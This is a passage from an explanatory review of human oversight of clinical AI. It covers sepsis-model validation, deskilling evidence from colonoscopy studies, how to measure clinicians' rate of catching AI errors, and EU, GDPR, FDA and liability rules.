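*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* notes that Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Epic disputed the Michigan study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

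The definition of sepsis matters because a warning is useful only if it arrives before doctors have recognised it. A billing code may show that a patient had sepsis during a stay, but not when it began. If researchers date the onset too late, a score that rose after treatment had started could count as a successful prediction.

The model's weak performance extended beyond Michigan. The meta-analysis, which covered more than 900,000 patients, found a pooled AUC of 0.65. Results from individual tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A hospital could not have known from Epic's figures where its own result would fall in this range.

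Epic has since replaced the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. This is a large improvement, but performance varied considerably between institutions, and staff would still face many false alarms. The researchers advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

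These studies tested the software's predictions, not what nurses and doctors did with them. A hospital needs different records to learn how well its staff correct an AI's errors.

### What a clinic has to record

Routine records can show how often clinicians follow an AI, how results differ between sites, and whether they change after a software update. They can't show whether patients are better off than they would have been without the AI unless there is a fair comparison group. A clinic doesn't need a comparison group to calculate its catch rate for the AI's errors, but it does need to record:

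- the AI's output for every patient, including those it did not flag, with the software version and threshold
- whether the clinician saw the output, and when
- the clinician's decision before seeing it, if the workflow allows one
- the final decision
- what the patient turned out to have, including patients whom neither the clinician nor the AI considered ill.

The last item is the hardest to get. PRAIM recorded most of the others. Radiologists in the study accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw and rejected the other 1,156. Nobody knows yet how many of the rejected alerts were correct, because most women sent home had no further tests.

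The same problem affects the "normal" tags. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women despite a "normal" tag, and 20 of them had cancer. The radiologists therefore caught 20 of the AI's errors and recalled about 94 healthy women for each one. To calculate a catch rate, the researchers also need to know how many women with a "normal" tag had a cancer that the radiologists missed too. They can find some of these cancers by following the women for two or three years and checking cancer registries. A clinic without access to a registry could have experts re-examine a random sample of the cases that both the AI and the clinician called normal.

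Clinics should also calculate how often clinicians catch the AI's errors, with separate rates for missed disease and false alarms. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, and the AI misses 10 of the cancers and flags 500 healthy women.

| AI's error | Number | Corrected by radiologists | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 500 | 450 | 90% |
| Missed cancer | 10 | 6 | 60% |
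| All errors | 510 | 456 | 89% |

The overall figure of 89% mostly reflects how well radiologists dismiss false alarms, and doesn't reveal that they and the AI both missed four cancers.

The 60% is also very uncertain because it comes from only ten cancers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%. A clinic could collect more cases over several years, but the software may change in the meantime. Vara's developer updated the AI models three times during PRAIM's 20 months. Clinics that use the same version could get a reliable figure sooner by combining their records.

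## Unassisted skill after working with AI

A reader study measures how well doctors perform without AI at one point in time, often before they have used the software at work. Anyone who applies the result to a hospital two years later assumes that the doctors' unassisted skill has not changed. If working with the AI has weakened that skill, the doctors will do worse whenever the software is unavailable. They will probably also catch fewer of its errors, since finding a cancer that the AI missed takes much the same skill as finding one without AI.

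A hospital might not notice the change. In the earlier example of an AI that is right 90% of the time, the doctor caught 30% of its errors and the team was right in 885 of 1,000 cases. If the catch rate fell to 20% and nothing else changed, the team would be right in 875. Accuracy would drop by one percentage point, although the doctor would be catching a third fewer errors.

Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where clinics already track adenoma detection rates and can switch the AI off for a day.

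### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the AI was automatically on for some days and off for others. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with those from days when it was off in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the AI.

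| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, on days without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, on days with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

After doctors started using AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas without it was 6.0 percentage points lower than before (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). A commentary quoted by Scimex called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

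The last row of the table affects how to interpret trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy. A trial run only in the second period would have shown a gain of 2.9 points with the AI, although a difference that small could be chance. Yet doctors using the AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of the gains in published trials may have arisen because doctors in the control groups had got worse. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this depends on whether those doctors had been using AI, which someone would have to check for each trial.

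The fall may have done patients little harm. In both periods, doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy. They found six cancers before they started using AI and eight afterwards on days without it. These numbers are too small to rule out a change in either direction.

### Other explanations for the fall

The trial used the date to decide which patients got AI, so patients seen on days with and without AI should have been similar. But the main comparison is between two periods, and patients were not randomly assigned to come in September or February. Zhou adds that the paper does not make clear whether every patient in the later group was part of the random allocation.

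The patients seen without AI in the second period included more men than in the first. Men have more adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues say this makes the fall more striking. But the patients were also slightly younger, and age affects adenoma detection more than sex does. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8% of younger ones. Adjusting for these differences barely changed the result, so they probably explain little of the fall, although the adjustment divided patients into only two age groups. It also could not fully account for the reason for the colonoscopy, which was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods.

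Critics' most prominent objection concerns workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that tired or hurried doctors may find less. The number rose mostly because Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the 795 did not include the screening examinations that stopped. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies. The suspension could still have affected the result by changing which patients came, because people who had been waiting for a routine appointment may have had fewer adenomas.

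The detection rate on AI days fits this explanation too. If the doctors had kept their skill and the patients had been the same, a helpful AI should have raised detection above 28.4%, but the rate was 25.3%. Either the doctors were searching less well both with and without AI, or there were fewer adenomas to find.

Another weakness is that the study included only 19 doctors, who averaged 42 unassisted colonoscopies each before the AI arrived and 34 after. The fall in detection rates also varied a great deal between centres. The later rates below are calculated from the paper's counts.

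| Centre | Before AI | After, on days without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be 4.5 points and could be due to chance. It isn't fair to drop a centre because its result was the largest, but the calculation shows how much the overall fall depends on that centre. Rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. That can explain why rates fell more at some centres than others, but it doesn't easily explain why they fell at all four.

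In their reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori (2025) call it hypothesis-generating and say the field needs better studies to find out whether the effect is real. That description is fair, because the study provides good evidence that detection without AI fell at these centres but much weaker evidence that AI caused the fall.

### Losing a skill, never learning it, and trying less hard

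People use "deskilling" for at least three problems. A survey paper, *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, defines it as a decline in skills a clinician already had, caused by less independent practice. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on expertise in medicine, describes accounts that also include trainees who lose the chance to practise and so never become good at the task. A third problem is that a doctor may keep the skill but make less effort, because they expect the AI to help or are in the habit of relying on it.

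The remedy depends on why a doctor does poorly without AI. Doctors need practice if they have lost a skill and teaching if they never had it. More practice may not help a doctor who can still find polyps but has stopped looking as carefully.

A failure to learn can't explain the Polish data, because all 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The data don't show whether the doctors lost skill or made less effort. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards reduced effort, suggesting that doctors become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without the AI. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months.

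The paper's counts strengthen that doubt. The doctors did 795 colonoscopies without AI in the first period and 648 in the second, so they still got about four-fifths as much unassisted practice. A skill built up over decades is unlikely to fade from lack of use when the doctor still uses it every week.

Automation research has found skill loss over longer periods. Budzyń and colleagues' reply cites a study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When their firm removed it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

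Some experimental evidence also supports reduced effort. Troya and colleagues found that endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking polyps. In a mammography experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, people detected less when they expected computer support. Neither experiment shows what happens on days when doctors know the AI is off. Reduced effort can explain the Polish result only if the habit of searching less carried over from days with AI.

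Doctors search the bowel while withdrawing the camera, so data on withdrawal times might have helped to settle the question. Shorter withdrawals would have been evidence of less effort. The researchers had no such data, which Zhou considers an important gap.

Doctors might also search differently without searching worse. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors who use AI spend less time watching for every polyp and more time exposing the whole bowel wall and judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI fails. The steady rate of advanced adenomas fits this idea, but nobody measured what the Polish doctors focused on.

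### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In June 2026, a prospective Norwegian study found no lasting change in skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.

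| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after working with AI than before, but the confidence interval runs from 24% lower to 12% higher. The lower end would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28% to about 23%, so the study can't rule out a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the six doctors did better afterwards and three did worse.

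Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because they measured unassisted performance at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the fall in the Polish doctors' performance was real, it may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit reduced effort better than lost skill.

The Norwegian study may also have been less able to detect a fall in skill. Its outcome measure excluded polyps under 5 mm, the ones AI most often helps doctors find and the ones they might miss first if they searched less carefully. The AI also made no difference to the experienced doctors' results while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough for its removal to matter.

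*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its rooms. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates did not change significantly. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Like the Polish doctors, they alternated between working with and without AI, so alternating does not always reduce detection.

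An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the Japanese study the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists, though it notes that the research team included developers of the AI. It also contrasts this result with the fall in unassisted skill in the Polish study, "especially among less experienced endoscopists", but all the endoscopists in that study were experienced. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide some harm.

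The two groups of Japanese patients may not have been comparable either. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) point out that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggest that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. It argues that cancers averaging 2 cm across are hard to overlook, so the difference probably reflects which patients went to which room. That explanation is plausible, but it means the matching had not made the groups alike.

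The three studies leave open whether AI erodes the skill of experienced doctors. If doctors were temporarily less careful while AI was in use elsewhere in their schedule, that would fit the Polish and Norwegian results but not the Japanese one.

### Trainees

Trainees could have more to lose from working with AI, because they may never learn to work without it, or more to gain, because it can show them what they have missed. Researchers have to test trainees without the AI afterwards to find out which is true.

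The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Once it was removed, their odds of finding a polyp, adjusted for differences between patients, were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). By then they had about 17 more months of experience, which would normally improve detection. The AI could have slowed their learning without causing a visible fall in detection, but the study had no trainees who worked without AI, so this can't be checked.

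In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three Polish endoscopists who trained with AI with three who trained without it, using the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each then did unaided. Those who had trained with AI had an adenoma detection rate of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found flat, sessile lesions in more patients (12.5% compared with 7.1%), and seem to have spent longer looking.

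This result comes from only six doctors, who were not randomly assigned to a type of training, so it is less certain than the 6,000 patients make it look. Individual doctors differ a lot. Before they used AI, the seven less experienced Norwegians ranged from 22% to 46% on the measure used in their study. A five-point gap between two groups of three could easily be due to which doctors were in each group. A randomised trial, the University of Thessaly's *Colonoscopy TRaining With or Without Artificial INtelligence Among Endoscopy Residents*, began in February 2026. It will test trainees after a year, but its planned enrolment is only ten.

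In radiology, studies described as showing "upskilling" sometimes measure only assisted performance. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, had eight trainees score the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays, 50 without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with AI always visible. The trainees made smaller errors and agreed with one another more with AI. But they did not read more X-rays without AI afterward, so the study can't show that they had learned anything.

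Studies that teach people with AI and then test them have had mixed results. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes one in which medical students who trained with AI became significantly better at identifying hip fractures. In another, on chest X-rays, AI made no significant difference. Students had 100 practice cases in the first study and only 15 in the second, and finding one kind of fracture is a simpler task. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports a randomised study of 12 radiology trainees learning to grade breast ultrasound. Those who learned with software scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. With 12 trainees in three groups, the difference between software and expert teaching is very uncertain.

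An experiment outside medicine shows how AI can improve people's work without improving their skills. Lenharo describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% and the others 67%. The AI users did especially badly at diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The assistant was meant to help with the task, not to train people as the ultrasound software was, and that difference may matter more than whether a trainee uses AI at all.

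### What clinicians fear

In a survey of American health workers published in June 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills, according to Lenharo. The survey covered physicians in general and did not measure their performance. None of the studies above measured whether radiologists or pathologists had become worse without AI after using it at work. Lenharo's article states in its subtitle that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians", and relies on the Polish study for its medical evidence. It does not mention the Norwegian study, published two weeks earlier.

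A hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's errors needs them to keep the skills to do so. Some hospital leaders think the worry about doctors losing skills will pass. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says, they rarely need to. Some other diagnostic skills may become unnecessary in the same way.

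### Proposed safeguards

The most common proposal is for doctors to work regularly with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend AI-off periods in routine work or simulation, separate audits of performance with and without AI, and displays that show the AI's uncertainty. In another letter, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov propose AI-off sessions for trainees, formal tests of competence, and teaching on the flat growths that the Polish study left out of its detection rate. Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgment.

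Neither letter cites a trial in which sessions with the AI turned off preserved anyone's skill. Mori told Lenharo that there was "no established solution" to deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues' reply mentions research on prompts that make people think before accepting an AI's answer, but better use of the AI is a different outcome from skill without it.

The colonoscopy studies indirectly test whether regularly working without AI preserves skill, and the results aren't encouraging. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, far more than most proposals would require. If AI caused their detection rate to fall, that much unassisted work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked regularly without AI and did not decline, but no group in their study used AI all the time, so the study can't show that the unassisted work protected them.

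Auditing unassisted performance is sensible but requires many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 800 unassisted colonoscopies before and 800 after. A whole centre could collect these in a year or two, but an individual doctor might take much longer. If the AI does help patients, those examined without it would also miss that benefit.

Testing doctors on stored images or video avoids that drawback. It would detect a loss of skill but could miss reduced effort, because doctors who know they are being tested may search more carefully than usual. A better trial would randomly assign doctors to do different amounts of work without AI, then compare the groups' scores on stored cases and their detection rates in real patients examined without AI. If only the detection rates fell, the doctors would still have the skill, and more practice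 would be the wrong remedy.

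## What a claim of human oversight has to show

Hospitals want doctors to keep their unassisted skills largely because they rely on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes. The safety claim is that an AI system's errors are acceptable because a qualified person reviews its output. This is true only if the reviewer corrects enough of the errors, without changing too many right answers, that the remaining harm is tolerable.

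With e for the AI's error rate, and c and f for the catch rate and false override rate as before, the formula for team accuracy becomes:

share of final decisions that are wrong = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases and the reviewer catches 80% of its errors. Of the 100 errors, 20 get through. If the reviewer also overrides 0.5% of the 9,900 right outputs, that adds about 50 new errors, for a total of about 70. If the reviewer overrides 1% of them, the total is 119, and patients would have been better off without the review. With an AI this accurate, a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors reduces the total only if they override fewer than about 0.8% of its right outputs.

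### Scores that do not supply the catch rate

A test of the AI alone measures e but not c or f. A test of the doctor alone shows how often the doctor is right across all cases, but the 100 cases the AI gets wrong may be much harder than the rest. Even the doctor's unaided score on those 100 cases could overstate how well the doctor would do on them after seeing the AI's output, because seeing a wrong output changes how people read, as it did in Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment.

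The catch rate can't be worked out from the number of times a reviewer overrules the AI either. Suppose two reviewers each overrule the AI in 100 of the 10,000 cases. The first picks exactly the 100 errors and so catches them all, while the second picks cases at random and would catch about one error on average.

| | AI's errors caught | Right outputs overridden | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
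| First reviewer | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second reviewer | 1 | 99 | 198 |

A manager who saw only that both overruled the AI 1% of the time could not tell them apart.

### How many errors it takes

A hospital can estimate the catch rate by collecting cases in which the AI was wrong and counting how many the reviewer put right. To estimate a rate near c to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, it needs about this many of the AI's errors:

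n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / m²

To estimate a catch rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about 62 AI errors (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01). If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the hospital has to go through about 6,200 ordinary cases to find them.

| True catch rate | Errors needed, within 10 points | Ordinary cases | Errors needed, within 5 points | Ordinary cases |
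|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97 | 9,700 | 385 | 38,500 |
| 80% | 62 | 6,200 | 246 | 24,600 |
| 90% | 35 | 3,500 | 139 | 13,900 |

A more accurate AI makes this harder. If it is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, 62 errors take 62,000 cases.

These figures assume that the hospital cares equally about every error. If it wants a separate catch rate for missed cancers, it again needs about 62,000 women, assuming the AI misses 10 cancers in every 10,000 women screened. That is more women than in either group of the MASAI trial, and the hospital would have to follow them for about two years to find out which cancers the AI missed. The resulting rate would be an average for the whole department. To get 62 errors for each of ten radiologists, the hospital would need ten times as many cases.

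A perfect record on a few cases is weak evidence. If a reviewer has caught all ten errors seen so far, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate still extends down to 69%.

### Planting known errors

A hospital could instead insert cases in which it knows the AI's output is wrong. Airport security services do something similar when they project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Evans and colleagues inserted test mammograms into a hospital's cases, but to study rare disease rather than AI errors.

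The correct answer is already known for cases with planted errors, so nobody has to wait two years for missed cancers to appear. But if errors are planted at the AI's natural rate of 1%, collecting 62 of them would still take 6,200 cases. Planting them in 5% of cases would reduce that to 1,240, but reviewers would then see about six times as many errors as usual, and might become more alert or lose confidence in the AI.

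The method has other drawbacks in a clinic. Doctors spend time on invented patients. Staff have to agree to the deception in advance, and someone has to stop the planted reports before they trigger appointments or enter a real record. Changing the AI's output for a real patient would be easier than inventing one, but it could cause the harm that the review is meant to prevent. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones, or the hospital will measure how well its doctors catch mistakes that the software doesn't make.

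A clinic that uses AI sees only how its doctors do with it, not how the same cases would have turned out with the doctor alone or the AI alone. Khosravi and Huo propose "replaying" a sample of cases under each missing alternative. A case is more likely to be replayed if its result is hard to predict, and less likely if replaying it is expensive. The chance is proportional to the square root of the difficulty divided by the cost, so an equally difficult case that costs four times as much has half the chance. A replayed case that had a 20% chance of selection counts five times in the correction, which keeps the average unbiased.

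When doctors review images, the AI-alone replay needs no new work if the clinic has saved the AI's output, but the doctor-alone replay needs a second radiologist who hasn't seen that output. Khosravi and Huo have tested the method only on simulated data and on data adapted from a chest X-ray study. A radiologist rereading old cases also knows that no patient is waiting, so replay could bring back some of the artificiality of a laboratory study.

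### What the law asks

#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

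None of this is in force yet. On 24 July 2026 the EU published an amending regulation that postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the part of the Act that contains Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Most diagnostic software belongs to the second group because it is a medical device.

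The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but people who are aware of the bias can still be misled, as the doctors in Qazi's trial were by wrong advice despite their training. Developers have to assess which oversight measures their system needs, but Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or require anyone to measure that share. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match, but adding a second reviewer doesn't show that either one catches errors. A regulator could argue that nobody can call oversight "effective" without measuring it, and technical standards may eventually require this measurement.

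#### Data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside this rule, though the rule doesn't require one for every decision.

How much this protects patients depends on the AI's role in the workflow. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, distinguishes AI that makes suggestions to a doctor from partly automated systems. A partly automated system might sort images into positive and negative and show a doctor only the borderline ones. No doctor reviews the images that the software classifies with confidence, so those patients have the stronger case for invoking Article 22. Hospitals that divide cases between AI and radiologists,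 as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, would have to deal with such claims.

European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further, holding that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case was about credit, so it isn't clear what the judgment means for a radiologist who relies heavily on an AI score.

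The rule therefore covers what the reviewer is able and allowed to do, and perhaps how much they rely on the score. But relying heavily on a score that is nearly always right may be good practice. An authority trying to tell a real review from a token one would learn more from the catch rate.

The AI Act does little to help patients here. It gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but van Kolfschooten notes that this right excludes decisions made with AI medical devices.

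#### The US Food and Drug Administration

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device in the United States. To qualify, the software can't analyze medical images, and it must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance to allow more software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

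This exemption depends on whether a professional *can* check the recommendation. The maker doesn't have to show that professionals do check it, or that they find errors when they do.

The FDA asks for more from software that analyzes images, which it treats as a device. It requires that several kinds of image-marking software improve readers' performance. Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to requiring evidence that the human and the AI work well together. But it concerns average performance, and a reader study of ordinary size includes too few of the AI's errors to estimate precisely how often readers catch them. A product could pass by helping readers find more of the cancers it marks, even if they overlook more of those it doesn't mark.

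For triage software, which only moves urgent scans up the queue, makers usually report how accurate the software is on its own and how much time it saves. The reasoning is that a radiologist will still read every scan.

| Rule | What it requires of the reviewer | Evidence that review works |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Able to understand, override and stop the system | No set measure |
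| GDPR, Article 22 | Some human involvement, or the right may apply; guidance says it must be more than a token | None specified |
| US exemption for decision support | Able to check the basis of a recommendation | None |
| FDA rules for image-marking software | Makes the final decision | Average performance with and without the AI |

### How liability bears on the reviewer

A reviewer who overrules an AI may have to defend the decision in court. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that most legal experts consider the human professional responsible for the final decision when AI acts as an assistant. It adds that once an AI tool becomes part of standard care, doctors may also face liability for ignoring it.

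Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with planted errors, also led a study of how potential jurors view lawsuits against radiologists. It appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025, and Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026) later brought it to wider attention. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists being sued, one for missing a brain bleed and the other for missing an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

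| What participants learned, brain bleed case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the disease. So a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning may be in a worse legal position than one who had no AI. Participants were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates. Bernstein thinks people otherwise assume that AI "gets everything perfect".

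The headline about doctors who disagree with AI is based only on two cases in which the AI was right and the patient came to harm. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm also disagrees with the AI, but is unlikely to be sued for it.

#### Chemotherapy cases

Earlier experiments tested how people judge doctors who follow or reject an AI's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave American adults a case in which an AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed whichever dose they got. Participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment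 in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries.

| Dose given, and AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.8 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | 5.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
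| Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |

The first two rows describe the same treatment and the same harm, and differ only in what the AI advised. In 2020, Americans rated the doctor about 1.2 points lower when the AI had disagreed. In 2023 the difference was about 0.4 points, which was still statistically significant. Among German doctors the difference could be due to chance, but they rated the nonstandard dose significantly lower when the AI had disagreed.

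People in these experiments judged written summaries alone, without deliberating as a jury or hearing competing experts. Tobia and colleagues add that liability risk also depends on how likely a decision is to harm the patient. A doctor who is sure the AI is wrong may still be legally safer overruling it. But most malpractice claims settle, and likely verdicts influence settlements, so potential jurors' views can matter even without a trial.

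#### What the incentive does to review

Radiologists face more legal risk for dismissing a correct AI warning than for accepting a false one. In the earlier example of 1,000 screened women, a radiologist who recalls all 104 women the AI flagged never has to explain dismissing a correct warning, but 100 healthy women have further tests. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore reduce the share of the AI's false alarms that radiologists catch. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he worries about this kind of defensive medicine.

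According to Bettelheim, Bernstein and colleagues also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce a doctor's risk. Bettelheim asks whether doctors will have time to do this. A hospital that bought the AI to save time may not give doctors enough time to check its results.

The American Medical Association wants the law to protect doctors who use AI as intended. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that it also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data. It wants hospitals and others that require doctors to use a particular product to be held responsible for the errors the product causes. This would put more of the cost on the organisations that choose the software and set the workload. However, fully protecting doctors might remove one reason for them to check the AI carefully. Disclosing error rates seems useful in any case,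 because it would help reviewers and jurors judge when overruling the AI was reasonable.

### Does requiring a reviewer do harm?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect. Second, because the policies assume they can, governments can adopt faulty or unsuitable algorithms and point to the human as the safeguard. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a front-line worker instead of the agency that chose the system or the company that built it.

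Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The medical evidence only partly supports Green's first point. The breast radiologists in AI-STREAM and the pathologists in Steiner's study did better with AI than either they or the AI did alone, so some experts can usefully review an AI's output. The second point fits the American exemption for decision support well, because a doctor's ability to check the software is one reason its maker doesn't have to prove that the two work well together. The jury studies also support the concern about blame. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, hospitals or regulators.

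Supporters of human review can reply that it has purposes besides correcting errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list several, such as taking responsibility for a decision, preserving a person's dignity and keeping things running when a system fails. They criticize many existing rules, mainly because lawmakers rarely say which role the human is meant to play.

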